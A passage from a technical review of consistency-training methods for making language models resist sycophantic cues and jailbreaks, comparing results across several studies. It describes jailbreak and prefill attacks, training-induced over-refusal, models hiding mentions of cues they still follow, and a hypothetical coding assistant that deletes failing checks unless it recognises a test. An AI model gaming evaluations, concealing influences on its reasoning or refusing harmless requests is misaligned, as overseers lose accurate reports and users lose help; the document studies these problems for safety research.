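| with an older model's answers | 6.1% | 17.4% | 83.3% | 69.9% |

BCT nearly eliminated successful ClearHarm attacks on Gemini, but Gemini also began refusing about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. The fall in answers on XSTest is less certain because it had only 86 prompts. These requests are deliberately misleading, so the figures overstate how often Gemini would refuse an ordinary user.

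The filter probably explains part of this over-refusal. Every example that passes it has a refusal as its target, so a student could reduce its loss by refusing anything that resembles a wrapped request, whatever its purpose. Multiple-choice training has no such shortcut, because the right letter changes from question to question. The usual remedy is to add harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful answers. Irpan and colleagues left these out to compare the methods in isolation. They expect that adding them would fix the problem, which seems likely, but they did not test it.

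The way they chose the final models also contributed. From runs with different learning rates, they picked the one with the highest harmonic mean of safety and helpfulness on separate validation data. This score weights safety and helpfulness equally. A model that is 97% safe and 75% helpful scores 84.6, while one that is 80% safe and 88% helpful scores 83.8. A developer whose users mostly ask harmless questions might prefer the second model, and some of the BCT runs did make smaller safety gains while losing less helpfulness.

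DPO often matched or beat BCT at stopping jailbreaks but usually led to more refusals of harmless requests. Its results on sycophancy were inconsistent. It was the best method for the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, raising its resistance to wrong suggestions from 48.9% to 72.0%, compared with 61.7% for BCT. But it lowered Gemini's resistance from 86.0% to 73.0%. Gemini's answers to the clean and cued prompts would usually have agreed already, so many of its "good" and "bad" answers may have differed only in wording. In those cases DPO would have trained it to prefer one phrasing of the same answer over another, which BCT doesn't do.

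### Answers from older models

In their blog post, Irpan and colleagues call the effect of training on GPT-3.5's old sycophancy answers "catastrophic". That word fits Gemini, whose MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. Chua's group had measured GPT-3.5 at 67.9% on a sample of MMLU questions, so Gemini ended up about as accurate as the model it was copying, though this may be a coincidence. Gemma 2 27B scored 76.9% before training on the same answers and 77.3% afterwards, so better models don't always fall to the accuracy of the model they copy.

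In the jailbreak experiment, the older answers were only one model generation old. Training on them left Gemini less safe than BCT did, but Gemini answered more harmless requests. The two Gemma 3 models became safer with the older answers than with BCT but answered fewer harmless requests. In the smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, ClearHarm attacks succeeded 33.7% of the time after BCT and 3.9% of the time after training on Gemma 2's answers. It answered 92.4% of WildJailbreak requests after BCT and 81.9% after training on the older answers. Neither source of targets was better for both safety and helpfulness.

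The three models scored only 0.5 to 1.6 points lower on MMLU when trained on the older answers than after BCT, and for Gemini the difference is within the margin of error. Training on fresh answers didn't prevent a drop in Gemini's general knowledge either. It scored 85.4% after BCT on jailbreaks, compared with 90.3% for the untrained model in the sycophancy experiment.

### Where the cue points and how to draw the target

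Chua and colleagues picked the option for each cue at random, so the user's suggestion was sometimes right. They wanted the model's reasoning to be uncorrelated with the suggestion, not biased against it. Irpan's group used only wrong suggestions. So did Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), who ran BCT as a baseline for their own method in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*.

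An ideal student ignores the cue, so it makes no difference whether the cues are random or always wrong. A real student may learn a cruder rule, such as "never pick what the user suggests", and wrong-only cues make that rule fit the training data better. Suppose the teacher is right on 80% of four-option questions and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. If the cue always names a wrong option, the target matches it in only 0.2 × 1/3, or about 7%, of the examples, so the rule fits 93% of them, compared with 75% if the cues are random. A model that learned this rule would do very well on tests in which every suggestion is wrong, and badly with a user who knows the subject. None of these groups compared the two designs directly, but random cues take no extra work and are the safer choice.

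Studies also differ in how they draw the targets. Chua's and Gupta's groups sampled them at temperature 1, while Han and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Sampled targets preserve the teacher's uncertainty on average. If the teacher answers A in 70% of samples, greedy decoding might make every target for that question A, and the loss is then lowest when the student gives A a probability of 1. This removes the 30% of targets that would have been wrong if A is right, but if A is wrong, it removes all the correct ones and trains the student to be certain of a mistake.

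Greedy decoding works well for questions the model usually gets right, but sampling is better if the developer wants the model to have calibrated uncertainty. When a reply includes reasoning, the greedy answer may not be the model's most common answer, because an early word choice can lead to an unusual conclusion.

Han and colleagues also reused their targets for most models. They generated one reply to each of 4,998 questions and paired it with every available wrong suggestion, which made 14,222 examples. This helps by directly training the student to give the same argument for D whether the suggestion is A, B or C. However, it also puts each bad reply into the training data several times.

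### How strictly to filter

Training can fail if the sampled answers aren't checked for format. In Han's experiment, some of gpt-oss-20b's replies hit the length limit before reaching an answer. The software stored their unfinished reasoning as the final answer and left the reasoning section empty. The model learned from these examples to skip its reasoning, and its performance collapsed. The researchers removed the faulty examples, leaving 12,266 of the 14,222 pairs, and trained again.

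A behaviour check is worth adding wherever someone can describe the desired behaviour in general terms. Telling a refusal from an answer takes no knowledge of chemistry, for example, so a developer can use a classifier to confirm that the model refused the clean request. Without this check, training might teach the model to comply with harmful requests however users phrase them, which is the reason Irpan and colleagues give for filtering. This kind of check doesn't work for exam questions, because judging a reply requires knowing the correct answer.

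Gupta and colleagues tested what happens when the correct answer is known. They kept correct targets, replaced wrong targets with the right answer where the cue named it, and dropped all other examples. This mostly weakened the result. Gemma resisted wrong cues less well than after ordinary BCT, and the training still reduced how often it followed right cues about as much as wrong ones. The filtered training did not clearly reduce how often Llama followed wrong cues.

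A side effect of the filter may explain some of this. By the researchers' counts, the filter would have raised the share of cues naming the right answer from about 20% to about 35% for Gemma, because it kept every example with a right cue and removed more than half of the others. The target matched the cue in every example with a right cue, so the filter made the cue fairly good evidence about the target, and following it somewhat was a sensible response to the data. Anyone who filters by correctness should therefore check afterwards how often the cue matches the target, and rebalance the cues if necessary.

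### How much general data to add

General instruction data works best as an anchor when the model being trained wrote the answers. At the start, teacher and student agree on these examples, so training on them has no effect on average. Once training on the cued prompts begins to change how the model handles ordinary requests, the loss on the general data rises and pushes the model back towards its original behaviour. Answers from another model instead pull the student towards that model from the first step.

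Chua and colleagues added 10,000 such examples, the same number as the BCT pairs, using GPT-3.5's own answers. On MT-Bench, a test that scores replies to instructions out of 10, the trained model got 8.4, the same as the original model. Without any general data it got about 8.3, so the data made little difference in this case. Adding general data also did little harm to the debiasing. When BCT pairs made up only 2% of a set of 100,000 examples, the BRR on untrained biases still fell by 34%, compared with 37% in the main experiment.

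That 2% amounted to 2,000 pairs, and the absolute number may matter more than the share. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* found in preliminary runs that BCT needed at least 2,000 pairs to reduce bias significantly, and added an equal number of general examples. Irpan's jailbreak runs succeeded with fewer pairs, perhaps because refusing is simpler to learn than ignoring a hint.

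Much worse outcomes are possible. Han and colleagues trained models with BCT on 100 harmful requests for five to nine passes, and they don't mention mixing in general data. Afterwards, gpt-oss-20b's score fell from 62.6% to 3.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 90.6% to 6.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. The GPQA score of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 57.1% to 16.7%. The smaller Qwen3-4B kept its science and mathematics scores but became much worse at following detailed instructions.

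The missing general data can explain only part of the problem. These models trained repeatedly on a tiny set of prompts, and nearly every target was a refusal, whereas Irpan's group made one pass through roughly ten times as many items. But general data is easy to generate and did not weaken the debiasing in Chua's experiment, so there is a good case for including it by default, and for testing mathematics, science and instruction-following before and after training.

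## Choosing what the model must match

BCT trains the student to reproduce an entire written reply, which is more than most developers need. Two good replies can differ in wording, length and whether they mention the cue. Matching the reply may also not be enough, because the student can learn to write the right words while the cue still affects its internal processing. Researchers have therefore tried training the student to match the teacher's internal activations, to write only text to which the teacher would assign high probability, or to pick an answer as often as it would without the cue.

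### Matching internal activations

A language model stores each token of a prompt as a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer of the model reads these vectors and adds something to them. Researchers call the running totals the residual stream, and they call the values at a given layer and token activations. Attention, one part of each layer, moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. A hint in the prompt can therefore change the activations of every token after it, but not those of the tokens before it.

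Irpan and colleagues first tested removing the cue's effect on the activations by hand. They saved Gemma 2 2B's activations at every layer and token while it read a clean prompt, then pasted these over its activations while it read the cued prompt, a technique called activation patching. The patched model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% for the unpatched model. Patching a single layer raised the figure only to 65%. Irpan and colleagues attribute the remaining 14% to ordinary factual errors and to the cue's influence after the reply began, when patching stopped.

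Patching requires a clean copy of every prompt, which a developer doesn't have when a stranger sends a jailbreak. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the student to produce the clean activations by itself. If $h^q_{\ell,t}(x,c)$ is the student's vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ of the cued prompt, and $h^p_{\ell,t}(x)$ is the original model's vector for the same token of the clean prompt, the loss is

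$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{\ell,t}\left[\left\| h^q_{\ell,t}(x,c) - h^p_{\ell,t}(x) \right\|^2\right]$$

The double bars mean subtracting one vector from the other, squaring each difference and adding up the squares. For example, if the vector were (1.0, 2.0) in the clean prompt and (1.5, 1.0) in the cued one, the loss would be 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The original model's activations stay fixed during training. The loss doesn't use a reply, so the developer doesn't have to generate one, but someone still has to check that the model behaves well on the clean prompt.

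The average covers every layer but only the tokens in the longest identical ending of the two prompts. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match every position, training went wrong. If the hint comes before the question, the shared ending includes the whole question. A hint at the end may leave only the few formatting tokens that close every prompt, which gives ACT little to match. Gupta and colleagues always put the hint first in training, so the loss covered the full question. When they tested with the hint at the end, ACT removed less than a tenth of the model's tendency to follow wrong hints.

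Training with ACT raised Gemma 2 2B's resistance to wrong suggestions to 64%, a gain about two fifths as large as patching's. The gap is probably due in part to patching replacing the activations for the whole prompt and not just its ending. Across the Gemma models, ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy about equally. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT made almost no difference (a gain of 0.7 points, compared with 3.2 for BCT).

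The two methods differ more on jailbreaks. The next table averages Gemini's results over two sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT and BCT together | 6.6% | 75.7% |

BCT stopped most of the attacks that ACT let through, but the BCT model refused about twice as many harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues suggest that ACT trains the model to detect harmful requests with few false alarms but many misses. ACT's trade-off was more favourable in the older Gemma 2 models. In the 27-billion-parameter version, ACT cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks from 71.3% to 13.5% without reducing answers to harmless requests. In both Gemma 3 models, more than half of the ClearHarm attacks still succeeded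 after ACT. Training with both methods gave results similar to BCT alone, perhaps because BCT dominated the training, with a loss weight of 1 against 0.0001 for ACT.

ACT also changed the model's style less than BCT did. One jailbreak told Gemini to play a boastful expert who never refuses, then asked how to extract a drug precursor from sassafras roots. The BCT model dropped the role and gave a standard refusal. The ACT model stayed in character, warned about poisoning and prison, and left out the instructions. A developer who wants the model to keep doing harmless role-play after safety training might prefer the ACT model's reply. The difference makes sense because only BCT trains the model towards particular words.

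### Matching attention or intermediate features

The residual stream is not the only internal quantity a developer can match. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tried two components that write to it. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. It expands the token's vector into a longer list of features, some strongly active and others close to zero, before compressing it again. Calling the expanded vector $m$, and averaging over layers and shared tokens, the MLP loss is

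$$L_{\text{MLP}} = \mathbb{E}_{\ell,t}\left[1 - \frac{m^q_{\ell,t}(x,c) \cdot m^p_{\ell,t}(x)}{\|m^q_{\ell,t}(x,c)\|\,\|m^p_{\ell,t}(x)\|}\right]$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The loss is 0 when they point the same way, whatever their lengths, and 1 when they are at right angles. Gautam and colleagues froze the MLP's weights and trained only the attention weights, so the student had to change what information reached the MLP.

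Attention has many heads, each of which spreads a total weight of 1 over the current token and those before it. These weights determine where the head draws information from. A head that normally looks only at the question might put 40% of its weight on "I think it's B" when that sentence is present. If $a^{p}_{\ell,k,t}$ and $a^{q}_{\ell,k,t}$ are the weights of head $k$ in the original model and the student, the attention loss is

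$$L_{\text{attention}} = \mathbb{E}_{\ell,k,t}\left[\text{JSD}\big(a^p_{\ell,k,t}(x)\,\|\,a^q_{\ell,k,t}(x,c)\big)\right]$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, $\text{JSD}(P\|Q) = \tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\|M) + \tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\|M)$, where $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it stays finite when one pattern puts weight where the other has none, which often happens when the prompts differ in length.

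All three internal methods worked very well on the type of hint used in training. Averaged over five open models, the biased reasoning rate on MMLU questions fell from 35% to less than 1% with ACT, 3% with attention matching and 4% with MLP matching. BCT reduced it only to 32%. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Chua's and Irpan's groups, so the training settings probably suited BCT badly, and the gap is weak evidence about how the methods compare. The internal methods did less well on a different sycophancy benchmark, where a model with no sycophancy scores 50%. The five models averaged 90% before training and 80% after ACT.

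Attention matching halved the success rate of ClearHarm jailbreak attacks on both Gemma 3 models, from about 50% to 24%, but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B already refused nearly everything before this training, which left little to improve and only 65 usable training items. According to the paper's appendix, the team did not run ACT on jailbreaks, so we can't tell from these results whether matching attention works better than matching the residual stream.

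Internal matching fails when the tokens that cause the problem have no counterpart in the clean prompt. In a prefill attack, someone writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely", and lets the model continue. These words come after the prompt, so the prompt's activations are the same with and without them, and all three internal losses start at zero. A version of BCT that trained on the reply itself, with some ordinary refusals mixed in, eliminated the attack's effect.

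Long conversations cause a related problem. Gemma 3 27B writes increasingly distressed replies when a user rejects answer after answer. Gautam and colleagues used its calm replies as training targets. BCT nearly eliminated the distress over twenty turns, while the internal methods made it worse. Most of the conversation had no equivalent in the clean prompt, so many sets of activations could lower the loss without producing calm replies. BCT had a harmful side effect here too, as the calmer model complied with 87% of ClearHarm jailbreaks, up from 49%, apparently because it had learned to keep engaging under pressure.

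In a blog post, Gautam and colleagues recommend internal matching when a removable wrapper causes the failure, and output matching when the failure develops over the reply or the conversation. That is a sensible starting point, but in Irpan's Gemini results, BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT did, even though those jailbreaks were wrappers.

### Scoring the student's own replies

A BCT student trains only on replies the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own words. If the student starts arguing for B because the user suggested it, it has had little practice at recovering, since BCT targets start that way only when the teacher happened to favour B.

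Han and colleagues address this with on-policy consistency training (OPCT). "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the student as it currently is. At each step the student reads the cued prompt and writes a reply $y$. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the clean prompt and scores every token of that reply without writing one of its own. The score for token $t$ is

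$$\delta_t = \log q(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.06, $\delta_t$ is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, and training makes the token less probable. If the teacher rates the token higher than the student did, $\delta_t$ is negative and training makes it more probable. Added up over a reply and averaged over the student's replies, the scores give

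$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(y \mid x,c)}\left[\sum_t \delta_t\right] = D_{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x,c)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

This is the reverse of BCT's divergence, which has $p$ first and averages over the teacher's replies. Both are zero only when student and teacher agree completely, but they penalise disagreement differently. Suppose the teacher is split evenly between A and C, and the student gives A 99% and C 1%. BCT's divergence is 1.61, because the student almost never gives an answer that the teacher gives half the time. The reverse divergence is only 0.64, because the student's usual answer is one that the teacher also gives half the time. A student that can't match the teacher exactly may therefore become overconfident under OPCT, which matters if the developer wants calibrated uncertainty.

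The teacher scores each token given what the student has already written. If the reply has argued for B at length, the teacher may also give "so the answer is B" a fairly high probability, even though it never saw the hint. Most of the useful signal then has to come from earlier tokens, where the reply first began to argue for B.

Han and colleagues compared OPCT with BCT, which they also call supervised fine-tuning, on three reasoning models. On average, the models adopted a user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after OPCT. OPCT hardly changed accuracy on clean prompts. One test question asked which of four factors raises the risk of lung cancer, with a note that a leading expert had chosen saturated fat. Qwen3-8B trained with BCT cited the trial linking high-dose beta-carotene to lung cancer and identified beta-carotene as the best-supported option,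 but then deferred to the expert. The version trained with OPCT cited the same trial and chose beta-carotene.

Both methods cut the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks from about a third to 4% or less, so this test barely separated them. The researchers then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model, rewarding it for obtaining harmful content. These attackers succeeded on about 97% of harmful requests against the untrained models, 5% on average after BCT and close to 0% after OPCT. (The BCT figure comes from the paper's results section; the abstract and introduction contradict each other on it.) Most of the difference between the methods comes from Qwen3-4B, where the attacker succeeded on about 12% of requests after BCT and none after OPCT. On Qwen3-8B the figures were 4% and 1%, a small gap on a test of 100 requests.

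The strongest evidence for OPCT is that it preserves general ability better than BCT. After sycophancy training with BCT, gpt-oss-20b lost between 15 and 35 percentage points on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following. After OPCT, it stayed within about 7 points of its original scores. In jailbreak training, the model's general ability collapsed with BCT, but OPCT preserved much of it, even though both methods trained repeatedly on the same 100 harmful requests. On every model and test, OPCT did at least as well as BCT or fell short by less than the margin of error.

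The comparison isn't entirely fair to BCT. In the jailbreak runs, BCT used a learning rate ten times higher than OPCT's, which could account for some of the damage. In the sycophancy runs, BCT had one stored reply per question, while OPCT drew four new replies per prompt. A BCT run with a lower learning rate, more samples and general instruction data would show how much of OPCT's advantage comes from training on the student's own text. OPCT is also much slower and more expensive. Three sycophancy runs took about 48 hours and cost $50, while six BCT runs took about 2.5 hours and cost $9, including generating the targets.

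### Matching how often an answer appears

BCT discourages the student from mentioning the cue, since its targets never mention it. OPCT probably does the same, because the teacher would give any mention of the cue a very low probability, but Han's metrics cover only final answers and so don't test this. ACT works on the prompt rather than the reply, so it doesn't directly discourage mentioning the cue. If it fully succeeds, though, the student has no internal trace of the cue to report.

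This matters because, in practice, training removes only part of the hint's influence, so the model still has something to report. Leaving out a sentence about the user is a simple change that applies to every prompt, while resisting a good argument for a wrong answer is hard and depends on the question. Training can therefore reduce how often the model mentions the hint more than it reduces the hint's effect on the answer. Researchers call this result obfuscation.

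*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* proposes matching only the outcome that matters. The method, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many replies and training makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. Let $T_i$ be 1 if reply $i$ picks the option that the cue names and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\rho_{\text{cued}}$ and $\rho_{\text{clean}}$ be the shares of replies that pick this option with and without the cue. The reward for reply $i$ to the cued prompt is

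$$R_i = -(\rho_{\text{cued}} - \rho_{\text{clean}})(T_i - \rho_{\text{cued}})$$

Suppose the model picks B in 40% of its replies when the user suggests B, and in 5% when nobody does. The first bracket is 0.35. A reply that picks B gets −0.35 × 0.6, or −0.21, and a reply that picks anything else gets −0.35 × (−0.4), or +0.14. Training makes B less common, and the rewards shrink as the gap closes:

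| B's share with the cue | Reward for picking B | Reward for picking another option |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.21 | +0.14 |
| 10% | −0.045 | +0.005 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | +0.029 | −0.001 |

In the last row, training has overshot. The model picks B less often with the hint than without it, so picking B earns a positive reward. (The rewards shown are the values before the training algorithm rescales them.) On average, the rewards train the model to reduce $\tfrac12(\rho_{\text{cued}} - \rho_{\text{clean}})^2$, which is in effect the loss.

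A reply that ends in A gets +0.14 whether it ignores the hint or discusses it for a paragraph and then rejects it. This is the main difference from BCT, which would make the reply that discusses the hint less probable.

Imran and colleagues tested rate matching alongside BCT on very hard exam questions. On cues not used in training, BCT helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but not gpt-oss-20b. Rate matching helped both models, and did as well as BCT on Llama. On the cue used in training, an argument for a wrong option, both methods worked, but BCT worked better.

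To measure obfuscation, they counted how often replies mentioned the cue, using only questions where adding the cue had switched the answer to the option it named. In both models, BCT substantially reduced these mentions for the trained cue and, on average, for the five untrained cues. The control without cues still mentioned them at close to the original rate, so the cued prompts caused the drop. Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of any untrained cue, and in gpt-oss-20b the average rate of these mentions rose.

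The exception was the trained cue, since rate matching significantly reduced mentions of it in gpt-oss-20b. This is probably because replies that discussed the argument were also more likely to accept it. If nearly every reply that mentions the argument ends in the wrong answer, penalising that answer also penalises the mention. Rewarding only outcomes therefore removes the direct pressure not to mention the argument, but can leave an indirect one.

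Some answers switch to the cued option by chance, which distorts the measure. Suppose that 30 answers switch before training, 25 because of the cue and 5 by chance, and that the model mentions the cue in 80% of the first group and none of the second. The measured rate is 67%. If training then prevents 20 of the 25 switches caused by the cue, the rate falls to 40%, even if the model still mentions the cue in 80% of the remaining 5. But chance switches can't explain the whole result. In gpt-oss-20b, BCT reduced mentions of the untrained cues without reducing their average effect. In Llama, rate matching reduced that effect as much as BCT did but left mentions largely intact. So there is fairly good evidence that BCT teaches models to mention cues less often even when the cues influence their answers, at least for these two models and this kind of question.

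Rate matching needs few questions but many replies. For each of 64 questions, Imran and colleagues used 128 replies to the clean prompt and 128 to the cued prompt, or 16,384 in total. Their BCT runs used 4,096 examples. Generating four times as many replies takes much more compute when the model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer.

The same freedom that lets the model keep mentioning the cue can also let its other behaviour drift. Imran's group added a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which discourages degenerate solutions such as giving every question the same answer. But when Gupta and colleagues applied rate matching to Gemma-2-2B-it, the trained model answered D to 54% of clean questions, and this preference explained much of its apparent resistance to untrained cues. An optional extra reward in the method ties the clean rates to their starting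 values, but the original experiments didn't use it.

### Whether the methods teach different fixes

Training curves suggest that BCT and ACT change a model in different ways. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, the distance between its activations on clean and cued prompts grew. When they used ACT, the BCT loss hardly fell. Gautam and colleagues measured the average change each method made to a model's activations on the same prompts. ACT, attention matching and MLP matching shifted the activations in similar directions, while the shift from BCT was unrelated to these at some points in the model and roughly opposite in its deeper layers.

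Gupta and colleagues looked at a different part of the process and found that the methods had more in common there. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads that carry a hint from the prompt to the answer. They trained models with BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching, then reset these heads to the values they have on the clean prompt. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the mistakes that hints still caused, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. All four methods had weakened the hint's effect, but the same heads still carried it to the answer.

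The findings are compatible, since different changes to the weights can weaken the same signal. A developer's choice of loss affects how strong the fix is, what drawbacks it has and what the model still says about the hint, but none of the four losses taught a model to judge whether a hint was right.

### Models that recognise a test

When a model stops mentioning a cue, the harm could be greatest if the cue suggests that the model is being tested. Suppose a coding assistant repairs faulty code when a task looks like a safety evaluation, but deletes the failing checks when the task looks like ordinary work. Its evaluation results would then be misleading, a problem known as evaluation gaming. The clearest warning a developer can get is a line in the model's reasoning such as "this looks like an evaluation".

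A developer could use consistency training to try to make the model act the same whether or not it sees signs of a test. Those signs would be the cue, and an ordinary-looking task would be the clean prompt. With BCT, however, the targets would never remark on a test, so training would suppress such remarks along with the difference in behaviour. If the model still behaved differently in situations that training didn't cover, its reasoning would be less likely to reveal it. Imran and colleagues name evaluation gaming as one of the settings where losing this evidence would be particularly serious.

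Rate matching is a better fit because it doesn't directly penalise the remark or need a clean prompt. Signs of a test often run through a whole scenario, in invented company names or a suspiciously tidy set of files, so there may be no single sentence to delete. The developer could write several versions of a task that look more or less artificial, and train the model to move its rate of misconduct on each towards the average across all versions. This is still a proposal, because the published experiments cover only hints in multiple-choice questions.

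Even if the training worked, the developer might not want to release the resulting model. If the assistant cheats more on ordinary-looking tasks and the developer uses those as the reference, training teaches it to cheat in tests as well. The tests become more accurate, but the model doesn't improve. A cautious developer could keep the trained copy for diagnosis only, run it and the original on the same test, and investigate any large differences. Some of these would be side effects of the training and not evidence of gaming. Missing real gaming is a more worrying error, and it could happen if the model learns to act consistently only on prompts that resemble the training pairs. The developer would then trust the tests more than they deserve.

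| What the student matches | What it needs | What it gains | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's written reply (BCT) | A clean prompt and ordinary fine-tuning | Strong protection against jailbreaks, and works on failures that develop over a reply | Silence about cues that still work, refusal of harmless requests, loss of general ability |
| Residual-stream activations (ACT) | A clean prompt with the same ending, and access to the model's internals | Fewer unnecessary refusals than BCT and more varied replies | Misses many jailbreaks, has little effect on cues at the end of a prompt and none on prefill attacks |
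| Attention patterns or MLP features | The same as ACT | Nearly eliminates the effect of the trained type of hint | Uneven results on jailbreaks, including one model that became less safe |
| The teacher's scores for the student's own replies (OPCT) | A clean prompt, the teacher's token probabilities and new replies throughout training | Less sycophancy than BCT and better preserved abilities | Slow training, possible overconfidence, probable pressure against mentioning cues |
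| The rate of one outcome (rate matching) | An outcome that a program can check, and hundreds of replies per question | Largely preserves mentions of untrained cues, and may work without a clean prompt | High computing cost, drift in whatever the reward leaves out, some silence about the trained cue |

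## When the removed text was needed

A user who writes "I think it's B" is sometimes right, so a model that ignores the remark to avoid being misled can also lose useful information. Most tests of consistency training can't detect this loss because every cue in them suggests a wrong answer. Gupta and colleagues tested BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching with cues that suggest the right answer.

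### Counting lost help as well as prevented harm

The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, which covered exam knowledge, common sense, logic and popular misconceptions. The models answered with a single letter. The only cue in training was a user's suggestion, always placed before the question. The test used 400 new questions, with six wordings of the suggestion at four places in the prompt. Each result is an average over three training runs.

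The team measured two rates:

$$\text{harmful} = \Pr(\text{model picks } b \mid \text{it was right without the cue, and the cue names a wrong option } b)$$

$$\text{helpful} = \Pr(\text{model picks the right option} \mid \text{it was wrong without the cue, and the cue names the right option})$$

Ideally, training makes a model follow fewer harmful cues and just as many helpful ones. Gupta's group called a fix selective if harmful cue following fell by at least 5 points and helpful cue following fell by no more than half as much. A model would pass if it went from following 60% of wrong cues to 20%, and from 70% of right cues to 55%, because the falls are 40 and 15 points. None of the trained models came close to meeting this standard.

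| Model and method | Fall in harmful cue following | Fall in helpful cue following | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 30 points | 38 points | 1.26 |
| Gemma, ACT | 25 | 31 | 1.23 |
| Gemma, attention matching | 21 | 28 | 1.32 |
| Gemma, rate matching | 38 | 42 | 1.10 |
| Llama, BCT | 4 | 15 | 3.55 |
| Llama, ACT | 19 | 25 | 1.33 |
| Llama, attention matching | 17 | 23 | 1.36 |
| Llama, rate matching | 38 | 47 | 1.24 |

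The ratio for BCT on Llama looks so bad mainly because BCT barely reduced how often the model followed wrong cues, and dividing by a number close to zero gives a large, unstable ratio. The other seven ratios also slightly overstate the problem, because the untrained models followed right cues more often than wrong ones, so the rate for right cues had further to fall. If each fall is measured as a share of its starting rate, those seven ratios lie between 0.84 and 1.06, which means that right and wrong cues lost about the same fraction of their influence in those cases.

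This comparison uses different questions for the two kinds of cue, because a model can only be misled on questions it would otherwise get right. The researchers therefore also took questions that a model answered wrongly both before and after training, and tested each with a cue for the right option and a cue for a different wrong option. After BCT, Gemma followed cues for the right option 6% of the time, down from 62%, and cues for the wrong option 5% of the time, down from 57%. Across all methods and both models, the two drops differed by at most 7 percentage points.

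### Why the training data can't teach the difference

One reason is the loss function, which a student minimises by ignoring the cue. The training data did not counteract this. Only 239 of the cues named the right answer, and the target contradicted 144 of those for Gemma and 114 for Llama, because the target was the model's own clean answer, which was wrong when the model didn't know the answer. A right cue came with a target that agreed with it in only 95 of Gemma's 1,213 examples, about 8%.

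Even those 95 examples do not teach the student to use the user's cue. The model had reached the right answer without the cue, so a student that ignores it can reproduce the target as well as one that uses it. This would still be true if users were right more often, because the targets in ordinary BCT never contain anything the model learned from the cue, so using it never helps the student match the target.

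### What a model could do with a bare assertion

It may be unfair to expect a model to tell right cues from wrong ones. "I think it's B" and "I think it's C" have the same form, so a model with no idea of the answer can't tell which user to believe. It needs at least partial knowledge, such as that C is wrong. The untrained models in the same-question test followed right cues about 58% to 66% of the time and wrong ones about 56% to 59%, so they had only a little of this knowledge.

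A model can still defer more when it is unsure. Suppose a model is confident on 80% of the questions it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong, and follows the user whenever it isn't confident. It will then follow 20% of harmful cues and 60% of helpful ones. If it followed 70% of both before, harmful cue following has fallen by 50 points and helpful cue following by only 10, so the model easily passes Gupta's test without evaluating the cues themselves. If it were equally confident on both groups of questions, it would follow harmful and helpful cues at the same rate. How selective a fix can be therefore depends heavily on how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

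### Changing the targets

Gupta and colleagues tried to build this kind of deference into BCT's targets. In one variant, Bayes-BCT, they took the original model's probabilities on the clean prompt, shifted them towards the option named by the cue, and drew the target from the result:

$$p'(a \mid x, c) \propto p(a \mid x)\,L(c \mid a), \qquad L(c \mid a) = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the cue names } a \\ \dfrac{1-r}{K-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

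Here $a$ is a possible answer, $K$ is the number of options and $r$ is the assumed chance that the user is right. With four options and $r = 0.8$, the cue multiplies the odds of the named option by 12. An option the model gave 10% rises to 57%, while one it gave 2% rises only to 20%. The cue therefore moves the target toward the user's option much more when the model was undecided than when it had nearly ruled that option out.

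The other variant was the filter described earlier, which used the answer key to keep, correct or drop each target.

| BCT targets | Gemma: harmful fall | Gemma: helpful fall | Llama: harmful fall | Llama: helpful fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers | 30 points | 38 points | 4 points | 15 points |
| Shifted, $r = 0.5$ | 23 | 31 | not tested | not tested |
| Shifted, $r = 0.8$ | 19 | 28 | −5 | 4 |
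| Answer key | 23 | 24 | 2 | 9 |

Both variants preserved more of the help but prevented less of the harm. With $r = 0.8$, Llama followed wrong cues more often after training than before.

The targets probably shifted because 80% of the cues were wrong, while the formula assumed that 80% were right. Many targets therefore moved from a right answer to a wrong one, and the student practised following wrong cues. The same formula would produce much better targets if users really were right 80% of the time, but this experiment can't show whether training on those targets would be selective.

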